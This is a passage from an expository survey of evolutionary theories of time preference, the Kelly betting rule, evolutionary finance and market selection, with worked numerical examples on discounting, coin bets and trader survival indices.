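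Ageing matters more over short delays. In a second model, Rogers assumed that each benefit goes to the investor or to one of her living descendants, whichever would do most to spread the investor's genes. Using birth records from nineteenth-century Utah, he calculated how a woman of 20 should discount a benefit that arrives when she is 40. The rate is 5.9% a year for the first five years, then 5.0%, 1.2% and 0.7% a year in the next three five-year periods, so she should value the benefit at about half its size. The early rates are high because her own expected future births fall. For delays of more than 50 years, the average rate is about 2% a year at any age, as the simple formula predicts.

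Young adults should therefore be less patient than older ones, which Rogers thought might help explain why they commit more crime. Changing life expectancy from 20 years to 80 had only a minor effect in this model, because Rogers held the population constant, so populations with more deaths also had more births.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment with the same title as Rogers's paper, raised a more damaging objection. A 20-year-old mother can save money for her newborn daughter to receive at 20, and a 30-year-old mother can save for hers to receive at 30. Each daughter shares half her mother's genes, so in a constant population both investments must double to break even. Doubling takes an annual interest rate of 3.5% over 20 years but only 2.3% over 30. No single interest rate can make both mothers indifferent between saving and spending, so Rogers's formula cannot hold for all such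 gifts.

Robson and Szentes built an example in which it holds for none of them. Individuals live for at most three periods and have an income only at age two. Mothers give to children who will use the gift at a younger age than the mother is now, and save nothing for a daughter to use at the mother's own age. The interest rate then depends on how food affects survival at each age, and it need not be near 2%. Robson and Szentes also found that Rogers had measured the value of offspring wrongly. He treated all children as alike, although those who receive larger gifts have better prospects. In their example, his measure leads to too little saving.

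Their criticism removes the prediction of a 2% interest rate but not the role of relatedness. In their model too, a mother counts a benefit to her child at half its value, and this halving is one of several influences on how much she saves.

### Disasters that strike everyone

Measured discount rates are much higher than these theories predict. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates of 12% to 20% a year. *Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies with Wealth in the Utility Function* (2019) reports a median of 35% a year across the average estimates from 43 studies. For 16 newer studies that allow for a special preference for the present, the median is 43%. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reports a mean of about 33% for adults, but notes that economists who fit models to whole economies typically use about 5%.

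Robson and Samuelson explain part of the gap by dropping the assumption that people die independently of one another. Droughts, epidemics and hard winters kill many people at once. Suppose a population grows by 2% a year for a century and then loses 86% of its members in a single year. It is back to its original size, so its long-run growth rate is zero. But throughout the century, people who had children early increased in number relative to those who waited. The disaster killed the same fraction of both groups, so it did not reverse that gain. Selection therefore favours the discount rate that suits the years of growth.

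In this example, the disaster adds about 0.9 percentage points to the average yearly risk of death but 2 points to the discount rate. If ordinary mortality is 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, although long-run growth plus average mortality is only 2.9%.

The general result is short. Let λ₀ be the growth factor the population would have if nobody died during the reproductive years, and let S be the fraction who survive each year, which varies at random but is the same for all ages. Then

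long-run growth rate = ln λ₀ + E[ln S]

The timing of births affects only the first term, so the discount rate is ln λ₀, the growth rate without deaths. If long-run growth is zero, the discount rate equals −E[ln S]. This is larger than the average death rate because shared risk slows growth more than independent risk with the same average.

Robson and Robalino quantify this using the Ache, a people of Paraguay who lived by hunting and gathering. If women have an average of 0.15 daughters a year between the ages of 15 and 45, and nobody dies before 45, the population grows by 5.5% a year, which is also the discount rate. To reconcile this rate with zero long-run growth and ordinary mortality of about 2%, they consider one kind of disaster that has a 5% chance of happening each year and kills half the population, and another that has a 1% chance and kills 97%.

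Shared risk adds more to the discount rate when the disaster is rarer. A disaster with a yearly chance of 1% raises an individual's average risk of death to only about 3%, so shared risk accounts for the other 2.5 points of the discount rate. With the more frequent disaster, the average risk of death is about 4.4%, and shared risk adds only one point.

But it is a strong assumption that a disaster kills 97% of people once a century, on average. Robson and Robalino cite genetic evidence that the population ancestral to modern humans fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. This supports the claim that such severe collapses can happen, but not that they happened once a century. The population also stayed low for about 100,000 years afterwards, whereas in the model each year's survival is independent of the previous year's.

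The explanation can account for the 5% discount rate that economists use for whole economies, but not for 12%, let alone 35%. Birth rates limit the discount rate in this model, because it can't exceed the rate at which a population would grow if nobody died, however many disasters occur. Robson and Robalino doubt that the highest figures measure patience at all, since rates found in experiments often seem implausible outside the laboratory. They suggest that difficulty in processing the choices may be inflating these rates.

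Disasters that affect some ages more than others can also make the discount rate vary with age. Under conditions that Robson and Samuelson consider plausible, the rate falls with age, so a young person discounts the near future more steeply than the distant future. This resembles the impatience for immediate rewards found in experiments, but people do not change their minds as a reward approaches, because the rate depends on their age and not on how long they have to wait. Robson and Samuelson also give a case in which the rate rises with age.

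### Lineages that copy themselves

If parents discount future benefits because they share only half their genes with each child, lineages that reproduce without sex should be more patient. The economist Robin Hanson (1997) drew this conclusion in *Evolved Preferences*, a message to a mailing list. He used a discount of one-half per generation, which he credited to Hansson and Stuart, though it is Rogers's result. This discount reduces the weight on a benefit ten generations away to about a thousandth. A lineage of exact copies in a population of constant size would give the same benefit its full weight. Hanson predicted "a future of very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians update their beliefs by the rules of probability).

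When a reader asked whether sex or mortality made the difference, Hanson answered that it was sex, because a parent's death is no evolutionary loss if it makes room for an equivalent successor. That is right for creatures that age or die. But a sexual creature that neither aged nor died could save its resources for its own later use, and so would also avoid the one-half discount.

Peter McCluskey (1997) objected that DNA has always been able to reproduce without sex, and that sex evolved despite its disadvantages because it produces better adaptation. More patient lineages might therefore still lose. Hanson replied that organisms used to have few long-term investments to make apart from children, so patience brought little benefit, whereas people can now invest in their children's ability to have children later. He added that sex used to be the only effective way to exchange information about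 how to build a better organism, but humans can now pass on culture, and he expected uploaded minds and AIs to be able to buy and sell designs for their components.

Another participant, Steve Witham, argued in a passage Hanson quotes that if the information used to make an offspring comes from more than one source, the process is still sex. This matters for the size of the discount because a lineage that replaces half its design with purchased parts in every generation might be no more closely related to its successors than a human parent is to a child, at least if the replaced half includes whatever determines its preferences. Hanson similarly argued that an idea that spreads from person to person should favour even more impatience than a gene does if the future person who benefits from a sacrifice has only a 10% chance of holding that idea. Over a generation of 29 years, that chance alone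 would give a discount rate of about 8% a year.

Hanson repeated the inference in 2008 in *Evolved Desires*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, and noted that sexual and asexual creatures also both discount for population growth. Robson and Szentes's criticism applies to the size of the difference he predicted, since the effect of relatedness on saving need not be exactly ln 2 per generation. A lineage that reproduces by copying can still have a high discount rate. If its population doubled every ten years, growth alone would give it a discount rate of 6.9% a year, well above Rogers's 2.4% for humans. Selection would then favour using resources to make copies immediately over investing them at a return of 5% a year, because the lineage's numbers would grow faster.

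## Why does the growth-maximising bettor overtake other bettors?

Patient savers gain on others by spending less, but how fast their wealth grows also depends on how much of it they put at risk. Someone who takes no risks earns only the safe return, and someone who stakes everything on every venture will eventually lose it all. Wealth grows fastest in the long run at a stake between these extremes. The Kelly rule is to choose that stake, and the engineer John Kelly worked it out in 1956 for a gambler with inside information.

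### A coin that wins 60% of the time

Suppose a gambler starts with $100 and bets repeatedly on a coin that wins 60% of the time. The odds are even, so a $10 bet either gains $10 or loses $10. If the gambler always stakes the same fraction f of current wealth, each win multiplies that wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. After any number of bets,

wealth = $100 × (1 + f)^wins × (1 − f)^losses

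The order of the wins and losses makes no difference. In a long run of bets about 60% are wins, so the logarithm of wealth grows per bet by about

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

The slope of this curve is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.2, so the Kelly stake is 20% of wealth. It gives growth of 2% per bet, enough to double the gambler's money about every 34 bets. In general, if a bet wins with probability p, loses with probability q and pays b dollars of profit for each dollar staked, the Kelly stake is p − q/b of wealth.

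This is how four gamblers with different stakes would fare after 100 bets:

| Stake | Growth per bet | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of finishing below $100 | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $724 | $450 | 6% | 0 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $5,050 | $749 | 18% | 0 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $220,000 | $78 | 54% | 0 |
| 100% | none | $8.3 billion | $0 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

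A larger stake always raises the mean, because each dollar staked earns 20 cents on average. The median is highest at the Kelly stake, and Ziemba (2016) lists this among the rule's good properties. Gamblers who stake 40% end with $220,000 on average, but more than half of that comes from the luckiest gamblers, about 1 in 9,000, who win at least 78 of their bets. Most of the others lose money. For gamblers who stake everything, the mean of $8.3 billion comes entirely from the one chance in 15 billion trillion of winning all 100 bets.

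The three smaller stakes never reduce wealth to exactly zero if money is infinitely divisible. But any stake above about 39% makes wealth shrink towards zero in the long run, even though every bet is favourable. With a 40% stake, median wealth is below $9 after 1,000 bets.

Each of these stakes also corresponds to an attitude to risk. An agent with logarithmic utility stakes 20%, because maximising its expected utility is the same as maximising growth. An agent stakes about 10% if its relative risk aversion is 2, and 40% if it is slightly less than 0.5. A risk-neutral agent stakes everything.

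### Why the logarithm matters

By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent results settles close to its expected value. The law applies to sums, but a reinvesting gambler's fortune is a product of many factors and can end up far from its mean. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. At a 20% stake, each win adds 0.182 to the logarithm of wealth and each loss subtracts 0.223. With a 60% chance of winning, the average change per bet settles near 0.020. The gambler with the highest average change ends up ahead.

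Suppose one gambler stakes 20% and another 10% on the same tosses. The first gambler's expected lead in log wealth grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. The 20% gambler has a 70% chance of being ahead after 100 bets and a 94% chance after 1,000. After 10,000 bets, the 10% gambler has less than one chance in a million of being ahead.

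Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, stressed that the growth-maximising bettor's advantage has nothing to do with how the bettor values money. He imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. The gambler's profits then add up instead of multiplying, so the law of large numbers applies to the profits themselves. He should bet as a risk-neutral person would, putting the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected profit, and in the long run he will get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently.

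### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly's gambler receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before betting closes, but some of the results are wrong. If the wire is right 60% of the time and the bookmaker offers even odds, the gambler faces the same bet as someone betting on our coin. Kelly showed that the maximum growth rate of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, as Claude Shannon had defined it.

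Kelly also proved that a gambler who bets the growth-maximising fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler using any other fixed fraction and stay ahead. The proof assumes that successive bets are independent, that gamblers can reinvest their winnings and that they can choose how much to bet. He left open whether someone could do better by changing the fraction over time, for example by betting more after a loss.

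In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, Breiman (1961) showed that such changes do not help. He assumed independent repetitions of the same game, a finite number of possible outcomes and infinitely divisible money. He compared the Kelly gambler with rivals who could vary their bets in any way, using everything that had happened so far. The ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly gambler's settles down to a finite number, whose expected value is at most 1. If the rival's shortfalls in expected growth add up without limit, the ratio goes to zero, and so does the rival's share of their combined wealth.

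A rival who departs from the Kelly rule only briefly can stay ahead for ever. Suppose the rival stakes everything on the first toss and then follows the rule. The rival has a 60% chance of winning that toss, and would then have $200 to the Kelly gambler's $120. Both would multiply their money by the same factors from then on, so the rival would remain 1.67 times as rich. The rival also has a 40% chance of losing everything. The expected ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly gambler's is therefore exactly 1, the maximum under Breiman's theorem.

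Breiman's other main result is that the Kelly rule reaches a sufficiently large target in fewer bets, on average, than any essentially different strategy. With our coin, a gambler who stakes 20% needs about 460 bets on average to turn $100 into $1 million, while one who stakes 10% needs over 610.

Later work dropped the assumption of independence. Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, proved that an investor should always maximise the expected logarithm of the next return, given everything known at the time, however returns depend on the past. The best stake may then change from bet to bet. Suppose the coin's chance of heads alternates between 80% and 40%, and the gambler knows this and can bet on either side. Staking 20% on heads every time gives growth of 2% per bet. Alternating between 60% on heads and 20%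 on tails gives more than 10%. *Beating the Best Constant Rebalancing Portfolio in Long-Term Investment* (2025) proves a general result of this kind for returns that come in independent blocks, where the best strategy cycles through a fixed series of portfolios.

These theorems establish who will almost certainly be ahead after enough bets, but not that everyone should want to bet the same way. The economist Paul Samuelson was a prominent critic of the rule.

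### The cost of overestimating an edge

Gamblers rarely know the true odds. For small stakes on our coin, growth is approximately

g ≈ 0.2f − f²/2

The first term is the stake multiplied by the gambler's edge, which is the average profit per dollar staked. The second is the growth lost to volatility, because a 50% loss takes a 100% gain to recover. The first term rises in proportion to the stake and the second rises with its square, so they roughly cancel out at twice the Kelly stake.

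A gambler who thinks the coin wins 55% of the time stakes 10%, and one who thinks it wins 65% of the time stakes 30%. Both get growth of about 1.5%, so small errors in either direction reduce growth by about the same amount, but a large overestimate does more damage than a large underestimate. A gambler who sees no edge at all doesn't bet and keeps the $100. One who thinks the coin wins 80% of the time stakes 60% and, after 100 bets, has a median wealth of two cents. Both have a vanishing share of wealth next to a Kelly gambler, even though the first loses no money.

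In an example from *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025), a stock is equally likely to rise by half or fall by a third in each period, while a bond pays 5%. The Kelly investor puts 20% in the stock. An investor who wrongly expects the stock to triple or fall by two-thirds expects a much higher average return and puts in 46%. This investor's wealth has a log growth rate of about 4.7% per period, compared with 5.2% for the Kelly investor and 4.9% for someone who holds only the bond.

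Lillo and colleagues note that investors often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount to limit their short-term risk. Staking half the Kelly amount on our coin keeps three-quarters of the growth and also protects against overconfidence. A gambler who wrongly thought the coin won 70% of the time would calculate a stake of 40% and halve it to 20%, which is the correct Kelly stake.

People also bet badly when they know the odds. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave participants $25 and half an hour to bet on a coin that they knew would come up heads 60% of the time. The 61 players were young and had quantitative training, yet about 30% of them lost everything.

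### Markets in which investors set the prices

Our gambler's bets do not affect the odds, but investors in a financial market move prices by trading. Another of Kelly's results helps connect the two cases. If the gambler can bet on every outcome and the bookmaker takes no cut, the best strategy is to bet the whole fortune each time, split in proportion to the outcomes' probabilities. With our coin, that means 60% on heads and 40% on tails. At even odds, this multiplies the fortune by 1.2 after heads and 0.8 after tails, as staking 20% on heads does. The split does not depend on the odds, although they still affect how fast the fortune grows.

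Hens and Schenk-Hoppé (2003), in *Evolutionary Stability of Portfolio Rules in Incomplete Markets*, extended this idea to assets whose prices depend on what investors do. Their work belongs to evolutionary finance, which studies investment rules as competitors for shares of wealth. In their model, each asset pays out once and an identical one then replaces it. Every investor saves the same fraction of wealth. An asset's price reflects the amount of money that all investors together put into it. Each period, a fund's share of total wealth is multiplied by

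the sum, over all assets, of (asset's share of all payoffs) × (fraction of the fund's money in the asset) / (fraction of all money in the asset)

A fund therefore gains share when it holds more than the average investor does of the assets that turn out to pay well.

Suppose there are two assets, A and B, and A provides 80% of the total payoff in half of all periods and 40% in the other half, so its expected share of the payoff is 60%. If everyone else splits their money equally, A is too cheap. A small fund that puts 60% in A and 40% in B multiplies its share of total wealth by 1.12 in A's good periods and by 0.96 in the others, for average growth of 3.6% per period. As the fund grows, its purchases push A's price up. Once the fund owns nearly everything, about 60% of all money is in A, and a small fund that still splits its money equally loses share.

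Hens and Schenk-Hoppé proved that this holds in general. Among rules that keep the same fraction of wealth in each asset at all times, only dividing wealth in proportion to the assets' expected shares of total payoffs is locally stable. This means that once the rule's followers own almost everything, small newcomers with slightly different rules lose share. Its followers also drive out small newcomers with any other fixed rule, and a small fund that follows it can gain share in a market dominated by any other fixed rule.

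But the proportional rule does not always grow fastest. When everyone else splits their money equally, a small fund that puts everything in A grows by about 12% per period, much faster than the proportional fund. If such funds took over, B would cost almost nothing, and anyone who bought a little of it would make very large gains. The ranking of rules depends on prices, and the proportional rule wins because it is the only one that grows fastest at the prices that result when it dominates the market.

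An investor can also survive without estimating any payoffs. Hens and Schenk-Hoppé show that someone who buys a fixed slice of the whole market, as an index fund does, always earns the average return. If all the others follow fixed rules, this investor's share of wealth stays constant, so the investor survives without coming to dominate the market.

Real shares last for many years, and investors can gain or lose from changes in their price as well as from dividends. *Evolutionary Stable Stock Markets* (Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé, 2003) finds that the stable rule for such shares is to divide money in proportion to the present value of their expected relative dividends. This rule may fail to invade a mispriced market directly. Under fairly general conditions, however, some slightly different rule can always do so, and a series of such small changes can bring prices back to their stable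 level. This requires investors to keep trying new rules.

Evstigneev and colleagues also exclude strategies that respond to prices, such as buying whatever has recently gone up. Like Hens and Schenk-Hoppé, they assume that all investors save at the same rate, because a fund that paid out less would otherwise gain share for that reason alone. Later models allow a wider range of rivals. In *Behavioral Equilibrium and Evolutionary Dynamics in Asset Markets*, Evstigneev, Hens and colleagues (2020) show that under very general assumptions some strategy survives whatever the other investors do, and that any other such strategy must eventually resemble it. *Capital growth and survival strategies in a market with endogenous prices* (2021) sums up a main result of evolutionary finance, that the proportional rule survives if the investor's beliefs about dividends are correct and is typically the only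 survivor.

### Trying to finish ahead of a rival

The investors discussed so far don't care about anyone else's wealth. In *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018) asked how an investor should behave to maximise their expected share of total wealth at a fixed date. Their model has two investors, and the second one's behaviour is fixed. If the second follows the Kelly rule, the first should too, so two Kelly investors are in equilibrium. If the second departs from the rule, the first should as well, in a direction that depends on who is richer.

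In their numerical example, a risky asset either doubles or halves with equal probability and a safe asset keeps its value, so a Kelly investor puts half in each. Suppose the rival takes too much risk and puts 70% in the risky asset. Over a single period, their formula gives these choices for the other investor:

- With 20% of the combined wealth, the best allocation to the risky asset is 20%.
- With half of the combined wealth, it is almost exactly the Kelly allocation of 50%.
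- With 80% of the combined wealth, it is 58%.

The poorer investor should bet against the rival's mistake because each dollar is a larger share of the total when the rival has just lost money. The richer investor should lean towards the rival's position to protect their lead. The advantage is small in this case. The poorer investor's expected share rises from 20% to 20.4%, compared with 20.2% under the Kelly rule. Lo and colleagues proved this pattern only for rivals who are close to the Kelly rule, and their simulations contain exceptions when the rival is far from it.

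If the contest never ends, the starting shares matter in the long run only if both investors' wealth grows at the same rate. Otherwise, the investor with the higher expected logarithmic growth ends up with almost everything, even without following the Kelly rule. On our coin, a gambler who stakes 10% will eventually own nearly all the wealth against one who stakes 40%. Only the 20% stake beats every other fixed stake, so a gambler can choose it without knowing who the rivals are.

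## Which traders survive in a complete market?

In most models of evolutionary finance, every investor saves the same fraction of wealth, so investors differ only in their portfolios. Real investors' beliefs influence both how much they save and what they buy. The market selection hypothesis holds that trading moves wealth towards people with accurate beliefs, until market prices reflect those beliefs.

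The main theorems apply to a complete market, where traders can buy a contract on every possible event. The simplest contract pays one dollar if a given event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Anyone who thinks an event is more likely than the contract's price implies can bet on that event alone.

### A market in coin tosses

Suppose two traders bet on a fair coin. One knows it is fair, and the other believes it will land heads 60% of the time. They start with equal wealth, and both have logarithmic utility and the same discount factor. They therefore save the same fraction of their wealth and, like Kelly's gambler, divide their savings between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. The accurate trader puts half on each outcome, while the mistaken trader puts 60% on heads and 40% on tails.

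Blume and Easley show that, ignoring interest, the price of each contract is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. At first, the heads contract costs 55 cents and the tails contract costs 45 cents. The mistaken trader's share of total wealth rises from 50% to 54.5% if the coin lands heads and falls to 44.4% if it lands tails.

Each head multiplies the ratio of the mistaken trader's wealth to the accurate trader's by 1.2, and each tail by 0.8, so a head and a tail together multiply it by 0.96. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the mistaken trader holds 11.5% of the wealth, and after 500 tosses with 250 heads, about 0.004%. Luck can delay this decline, since the mistaken trader has a 14% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses.

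These changes in wealth follow Bayes's rule for updating beliefs. Imagine a statistician who starts out thinking the coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 60% of the time. After one head, the statistician would give the second possibility a probability of 54.5%, which is also the mistaken trader's share of wealth at that point. The two numbers stay equal after every later toss, and the price of the heads contract always equals the statistician's probability that the next toss will be a head.

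A statistician who considers only wrong hypotheses will settle on the one closest to the truth. Similarly, if every trader is wrong, market prices come to reflect the beliefs of the trader closest to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but one trader believes the chance of heads is 60% and the other believes it is 35%. The first eventually holds all the wealth, and a contract that pays $1 on heads ends up costing 60 cents, ten cents too much.

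### How to measure a mistaken belief

Relative entropy measures how far a trader's beliefs are from the truth. If event s has a true probability p(s) and the trader believes it is q(s), then

relative entropy = the sum, over all events, of p(s) × ln[p(s)/q(s)]

For the trader who believes a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, this is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.020

In the example, relative entropy is the average amount by which the logarithm of the mistaken trader's relative wealth fell per toss. It is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Small errors cause small losses, and doubling an error roughly quadruples the loss. A trader who believes in 70% heads loses 0.087 per toss on this measure. For a trader who is certain of heads, relative entropy is infinite, because that trader loses everything on the first tail.

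The growth rate of Kelly's gambler is also a relative entropy. The bookmaker's even odds imply a fair coin, but the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to the implied ones is 0.020, which matches the 2% growth per bet that the gambler earned at the bookmaker's expense.

### Why risk aversion drops out

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that among agents who have the same discount factor and choose their own saving, accurate forecasters prosper most. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning one where nobody can gain, by their own estimate, without someone else losing. Complete markets produce such allocations. In these economies, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives.

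The proof assumes that total output stays between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling, and that the value of a little more consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Consider a contract that pays out at date t if a particular sequence of heads and tails has occurred. One more unit of consumption from it is worth βᵗ × P × u′(c) to a trader, where P is the probability the trader gives to that sequence and u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption at that point. All traders face the same price for the contract and buy it until its value to them is in line with that price. For two traders, A and B, this means that

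u′(c_B)/u′(c_A) = k × (β_A/β_B)ᵗ × P_A/P_B

where k depends on how much wealth each had at the start, and the function u may differ between them. As the tosses accumulate, the law of large numbers makes the logarithm of P_A/P_B grow at an average rate equal to B's relative entropy minus A's. The logarithm of the whole right-hand side therefore grows at an average rate equal to B's survival index minus A's, where

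survival index = −ln β + relative entropy

The term −ln β is the continuously compounded discount rate. Blume and Easley define the index with the opposite sign, as ln β minus relative entropy, so in their papers the trader with the highest index wins.

If B's index is higher than A's, the ratio on the left grows without limit. For this to happen, extra consumption must become either almost worthless to A or ever more valuable to B. Output has a ceiling, so A can never consume enough to make extra consumption almost worthless. Extra consumption must therefore become ever more valuable to B, so B's consumption falls towards zero.

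Risk aversion affects only how quickly the mistaken trader vanishes. If both traders in the coin market had a relative risk aversion of 3 and started with equal consumption, the mistaken one would still consume 34% of the total after 100 tosses with 50 heads, compared with 11.5% under logarithmic utility. More risk-averse traders make smaller bets against each other, so they lose less per toss from their mistakes.

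The proof does not cover risk-neutral traders, because they value an extra dollar equally no matter how little they have. Such a trader would put everything on whichever contract looked cheapest and could lose it all in one toss.

Blume and Easley also give an intuitive explanation. A trader who believes that a coin lands heads 60% of the time is certain that, over endless tosses, the proportion of heads will settle at 60%. This trader sees no value in claims on wealth in worlds where the proportion settles at 50%, and will sell them all to get more wealth in the worlds that seem possible. The accurate trader buys those claims, and the proportion then does settle at 50%. This exchange requires contracts on the events that traders disagree about, so the theorems can fail in an incomplete market.

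### Patience against accuracy

The survival index shows how much error patience can make up for. Suppose the mistaken trader has a discount factor of 0.99 and the accurate trader has one of 0.96.

| Trader | −ln β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 60% heads, discount factor 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Believes 50% heads, discount factor 0.96 | 0.041 | 0 | 0.041 |

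The mistaken trader has the lower index and dominates. With logarithmic utility, the accurate trader still gains from the bets on average, but spends 4% of their wealth each period, while the mistaken trader spends 1%. If they start with equal wealth, the mistaken trader is about 178 times as rich after 500 tosses, 250 of them heads. The accurate trader would need a discount factor above 0.97 to overcome the mistaken trader's greater patience.

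The mistaken trader's victory also makes prices permanently wrong. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, prove that prices converge to the beliefs of the trader with the best survival index, if total output is constant and no other trader ties for the best index. In this example, the heads contract eventually costs about 60 cents, even though an accurate forecaster was in the market from the start. Wealth reliably moves to the traders with the most accurate beliefs only when all traders are equally patient. If their beliefs are equally accurate, the index favours the most patient trader, as Ramsey conjectured.

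### Ties and slow learners

Suppose two traders have the same discount factor, but one believes a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and the other believes 40%. Their errors are equally large, so their survival indices are equal. If they also have logarithmic utility and equal wealth, their errors cancel out and the heads contract starts at the correct price of 50 cents.

The price then changes with each toss. Each extra head multiplies the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by 1.5, and each extra tail divides it by 1.5. After ten more heads than tails, the first trader owns 98% of the wealth, and the price is close to 60 cents. If the tosses continue for long enough, a fair coin will produce arbitrarily large leads for both heads and tails. Each trader therefore repeatedly comes to own almost all the wealth, and the price keeps moving between 40 and 60 cents. In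 this market, averaging the two beliefs gave the right price, but shifts in wealth between the traders moved the price away from it.

A trader can tie for the best index and still vanish. In an example from Blume and Easley, an accurate trader has the same index as several others who are more patient but mistaken. The accurate trader does best when each outcome has occurred about as often as expected. But when each period has at least four possible outcomes, the counts eventually drift away from their expected values and never come close again. From then on, at least one of the mistaken traders always has beliefs that fit the record better, and the accurate trader vanishes.

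Traders can also learn from the tosses. Suppose one trader knows that the coin is fair, while another starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely and updates by Bayes's rule. They have logarithmic utility, equal starting wealth and equal discount factors. The learner has 12% as much wealth as the first trader after 100 tosses with 50 heads, and 1.3% as much after 10,000 tosses with 5,000 heads. The learner's error per toss shrinks towards zero, so the two have the same survival index in the long run, but the small losses add up without limit. In general, Blume and Easley find that among learners who all consider the true model possible, those with more unknown quantities to estimate vanish.

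Majumdar (2026), in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, gives an exact condition for survival in a related case, where two traders with the same preferences disagree about economic growth and one of them is always right. The other trader's share of consumption vanishes if and only if the sum of their squared errors grows without limit. If the error is 1 percentage point in the first year, a half in the second, a third in the third and so on, the sum stays finite and the trader survives. If the error shrinks only with the square root of time, the sum grows without limit and the trader's share vanishes. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel out, because they are squared.

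### When the economy grows

The proof that risk aversion drops out needs a ceiling on output. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, removed the ceiling and studied an economy whose output grows at a steady average rate with random fluctuations. Traders may differ in patience, risk aversion and beliefs about growth. In this setting, a trader's belief error is

δ = (believed growth rate − true growth rate)/volatility

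where volatility is the standard deviation of yearly growth. The relative entropy of the trader's beliefs is δ²/2 per year.

To derive the new index, imagine a trader who consumes a fixed share of output, and ask how the value that this trader places on future consumption falls with time. Three effects add up:

- Discounting lowers the value by ρ a year, where ρ is the discount rate.
- The trader becomes richer, so extra consumption matters less. If g is the mean yearly growth of the logarithm of output and θ is the trader's relative risk aversion, this lowers the value by θg a year.
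- The trader gives too little probability to what actually happens, which lowers the value by δ²/2 a year on average.

The survival index is therefore

ρ + θg + δ²/2

Traders with a low index place a high value on distant consumption, so they buy it from the others. Yan proved that only the trader with the lowest index survives. Once that trader owns nearly everything, any other trader's share of consumption shrinks at a yearly rate equal to the difference between the two traders' indices, divided by the other trader's risk aversion. If g is zero, the index reduces to the one for a bounded economy.

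Suppose g is 2% and two traders have the same discount rate. The growth term is 0.02 for a trader with logarithmic utility and 0.06 for one with a relative risk aversion of 3. If both have accurate beliefs, the logarithmic trader dominates. If only the other trader has accurate beliefs, the logarithmic trader still dominates as long as δ²/2 is less than 0.04, which means an error of less than about 0.28. If the volatility of output is 3%, the logarithmic trader could misjudge the growth rate by up to 0.85 percentage points in either direction and still dominate.

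Low risk aversion helps a trader only if g, the average growth rate minus half the variance, is positive (Cvitanić, Jouini and colleagues, 2011, *Financial Markets Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Agents*). With average growth of 2% and a volatility of 25%, g is about −1.1%, and the more risk-averse of two otherwise identical traders wins in the long run. Even when g is positive, consumption shares can shift toward the more risk-averse trader for a while. Cvitanić and colleagues find that when output is very low, the largest share of consumption goes to the trader who demands the highest reward for bearing risk, usually out of caution or pessimism.

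### Why the less risk-averse trader saves more

Blume and Easley point out that bold traders win in a growing economy even when there is no risk, so the result doesn't depend on their buying risky assets with high returns. They therefore consider it misleading to describe the effect as one of risk aversion.

In the standard utility function, one number, θ, sets both how much a trader dislikes gambles and how much they dislike uneven consumption from year to year. In a growing economy, a trader with a high θ expects to be richer later and wants to enjoy some of that wealth now, so they save less or borrow.

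Suppose there is no risk, output grows by 2% a year and both traders have a discount rate of 1%. Once the logarithmic trader owns nearly everything, that trader's consumption must grow by 2% a year, so the interest rate must be 3% under the rule for optimal saving. At that rate, a trader with θ = 3 chooses consumption growth of only (3% − 1%)/3, or 0.67% a year, and loses share. If the trader with θ = 3 owned nearly everything instead, the interest rate would be 7%. The logarithmic trader's consumption would then grow by 6% a year and catch up.

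The ranking can reverse when traders judge their consumption against a standard of living that rises with total output, as they do in *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses*. If h measures how much this standard matters to them, the index contains θ + (1 − θ)h in place of θ. When h is 0.5, this term is 2 for a trader with θ = 3, the same as for a trader with θ = 2 who ignores the standard. When h is 1, the term is 1 for everybody, and differences in θ no longer affect who survives. When h is 1.2, it is 0.6 for a trader with θ = 3 and 1 for a trader with logarithmic utility, so the more risk-averse trader wins. That trader wants more strongly to keep up with the rising standard, and must save and invest to do so.

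### How this fits with the Kelly rule

Traders with logarithmic utility won the betting contests of the previous section, but they have no special advantage in a bounded economy and lose to less risk-averse traders in a growing one. The results differ because traders in these economies choose how much to save. According to Sandroni, Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if all agents have the same savings rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of next period's outcomes eventually hold all the wealth. If no agent does this, the most accurate forecaster does not necessarily win.

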